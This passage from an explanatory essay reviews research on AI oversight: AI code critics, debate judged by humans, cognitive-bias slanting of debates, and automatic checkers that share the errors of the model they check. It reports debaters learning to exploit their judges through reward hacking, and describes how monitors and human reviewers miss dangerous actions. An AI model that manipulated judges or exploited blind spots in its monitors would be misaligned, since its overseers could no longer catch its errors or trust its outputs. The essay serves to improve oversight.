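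The critic also invented bugs and complained about trivia more often than people did. The researchers could make it write longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but contained more false ones. Contractors who started from the critic's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and invented fewer bugs than the critic. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, and the teams caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, so the person mainly helped by removing false alarms.

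OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the example with the critique. These reviewers found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when a second person reviewed "flawless" examples without a critique. The critic therefore seems to have directed people to examples that deserved another look, though it may also have led some reviewers to see problems that weren't there. About three-quarters of the critiques did not lead to a substantially lower rating, so reviewers spent most of their time on minor or imaginary flaws.

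### Debates in front of a human judge

An AI critic may be wrong, and a person who can't judge a piece of code may not be able to judge criticism of it either. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and attack each other's arguments, and a person picks the winner. Supporters hope that a lie will be harder to defend than the truth when an opponent is looking for flaws.

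In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about short stories that only the AIs could read. Some people judged a debate between AIs, while others questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges did best with debate, but they had software that marked which quotations really came from the story. The researchers told judges to trust only those quotations, and acknowledge that without the software, a debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to find out.

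Later experiments used subjects people already had opinions about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and made sure about half of the judges started with a false belief. The table shows how often people chose the right answer before and after getting help. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the "before" figure is for people who had no help.

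| Experiment | With one adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

Debate did better each time, but the gains were smaller in the experiments without marked quotations. In the last of these, judges' final scores were only slightly better than chance. The debate group also started with a much lower score than the adviser group. The groups had about 90 and 80 people, so the difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

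Debate seems to help partly by protecting people from bad advice. In the COVID-19 experiment, when a single adviser argued against a judge's correct answer, about half of the judges abandoned it. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 23% of sessions with an adviser and 9% of debates. But each task took about 11 minutes. At that rate, the housing manager would need more than three and a half hours to check her 20 claims, so she could use debate to check the grant that her whole budget depends on, but not the full report.

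Combining several judges' verdicts may help more than making one judge work longer. When Carro and colleagues pooled individual verdicts and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Having judges discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement.

### How a slanted argument sways the judge

A debate helps only if judges respond to the evidence more than to the way a debater presents it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective puzzles and name the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments in a style meant to exploit a common bias, while keeping to the facts of the story. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it accused the real culprit.

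The shift is moderate and uncertain, plausibly between about 3 and 14 points, and no single style had a statistically significant effect. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so an ordinary debate would probably contain less slant. They also slanted only one side at a time, and two equally manipulative debaters might partly cancel each other out. But if judges would otherwise be right 70% of the time, a slant in favour of the wrong answer could lower that to about 61%.

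Training could make this worse by rewarding debaters for whatever wins. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found benefits from debate when an AI judge supplied the training signal, but it predicts that debaters will learn to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

Organisations could reduce the damage by discarding low-confidence verdicts. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, about two-thirds of verdicts had at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. Carro and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern, with accuracy rising from 61% to 74% at the same cut-off. Someone would still have to decide the cases whose verdicts were discarded.

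### Help compared with simple trust

The single adviser in these debate experiments argued for a wrong answer half the time, which makes it a weak baseline. A real assistant is right more often, so a useful form of help should produce better judgments than just accepting the assistant's answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) write in *Confirmation Bias* that they know of no published test in which human judges with a debate or similar help did better than judges who saw only a leading model's answer.

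In one experiment, suggestions from GPT-4 did not make people more accurate at checking its answers. The 106 freelancers who took part judged its answers to 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They knew that most of the answers were right. They spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, and half of them also received the model's suggestions about what to look up. Those with the suggestions were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. Anyone who had accepted every answer would have scored 75% and saved about 16 hours.

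Doing research even made people more confident in the model's wrong answers. Many took finding no contradiction as confirmation, although they often lacked the knowledge to recognise one. For the questions the model got wrong, experts later judged that only 39% of its suggestions would have led a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people chatting with a model outperformed both the model alone and people working without it. On the factual questions, people were right more often after shorter conversations. This suggests they answered what they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. That strategy raises scores but doesn't catch the model's errors on questions beyond the person's knowledge.

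These results come from an old model, simple kinds of help and people outside their own fields, and Recchia and colleagues caution against applying them to every form of debate. Trained people on a narrower task may do better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who review requests for court rulings against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers alone did worse than the assistant on every legal requirement, but with its help they matched or beat it on most. They caught most of its mistakes, and gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following the mistakes they missed. Having specific requirements to check against the documents may have helped them, whereas a novice in surgery has nothing so definite to look for.

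### When maker and checker make the same mistakes

In both arrangements, the system that checks an output may miss the same errors as the system that produced it. In Claude Code, for example, one Claude model checks the actions of another.

The effect on a second check can be large. Suppose two checkers each miss a share m of errors, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The share that both miss is

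m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two checkers each miss 17% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only about 3% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, about 10% do. If they always miss the same errors, the second checker adds nothing.

Shared mistakes could also have distorted Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. Any harm in an automatically checked session is harm the check allowed. If the grading model tended to overlook the same things as the check, it would have undercounted harm in those sessions more than in the manual ones, and the 2.4% would be too low. Having people grade a sample could show whether this happened.

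Mixing different models may help. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss debates. Panels of different models went from 58% to 64% accuracy during the discussion, while panels of copies of one model went from 51% to 48%, a drop that could be chance. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a correct view than to correct a wrong one. The reverse was true in the mixed panels. However, the researchers told about half the judges to start with a false belief, so the experiment shows how errors spread in a discussion, not how often models make the same error unprompted.

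People and AI systems make somewhat different mistakes, which is a reason to keep people involved. For the 280 sentences where Google DeepMind's AI fact-checker had low confidence, its accuracy was 27 points lower than on the full set, while the workers' accuracy was only nine points lower. Anthropic's results give less support for this, since its testers did worse on the commands that the check missed than on those it blocked.

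A checker that is a copy of the model it checks can still be useful if it has separate evidence. The debaters in the experiment by Khan and colleagues were copies of one model, but they had opposing goals, and the judge could see which quotations were real. A checker that runs a program or opens the cited page can likewise find an error that it would have made itself. But if both copies misread the page in the same way, the checker will miss the error.

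### Trusting the checker and losing practice

A reviewer backed by an automatic check may stop looking. Suppose the check catches 83% of dangerous actions, and her misses are unrelated to its misses. If she would catch 60% of what gets past it, together they catch about 93%. If she relaxes and catches none, the total falls to 83%, and more than twice as many dangerous actions get through. If she would have caught only 13.6%, relaxing lowers the total from about 85% to 83%. Misplaced trust in the check therefore does the most harm when the reviewer is skilled, like the specialist who looks after a company's live systems.

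Designers can help reviewers by showing them the evidence and withholding the verdict, as in the Google DeepMind experiment. But the right amount of help may change with practice. As the workers in that experiment improved, even the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of help that steered them towards an answer made them less accurate. A company that tests its tool only on new reviewers could hinder its experienced ones.

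It is encouraging that people in that experiment got better with practice. But screening can take that practice away by removing the ordinary cases, which was Bainbridge's worry about automation. On the 280 doubtful sentences, the workers beat the AI by about 11 points. If lack of practice had lowered their score by more than that, giving them those sentences would have made the overall result worse than using the AI alone. The experiment did not follow anyone long enough to show whether people lose skill this way.

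The bank could keep its loan officer in practice with a random sample of ordinary files, but random sampling works badly when dangers are rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the check misses 17% of those, only about one in 6,000 of the actions it allows is dangerous. Someone who reviewed 1,000 allowed actions at random would have an 84% chance of seeing no dangerous ones, and would mostly practise approving harmless commands. Planting errors would give reviewers more useful practice and let the organisation measure how often both the check and the reviewers miss them.
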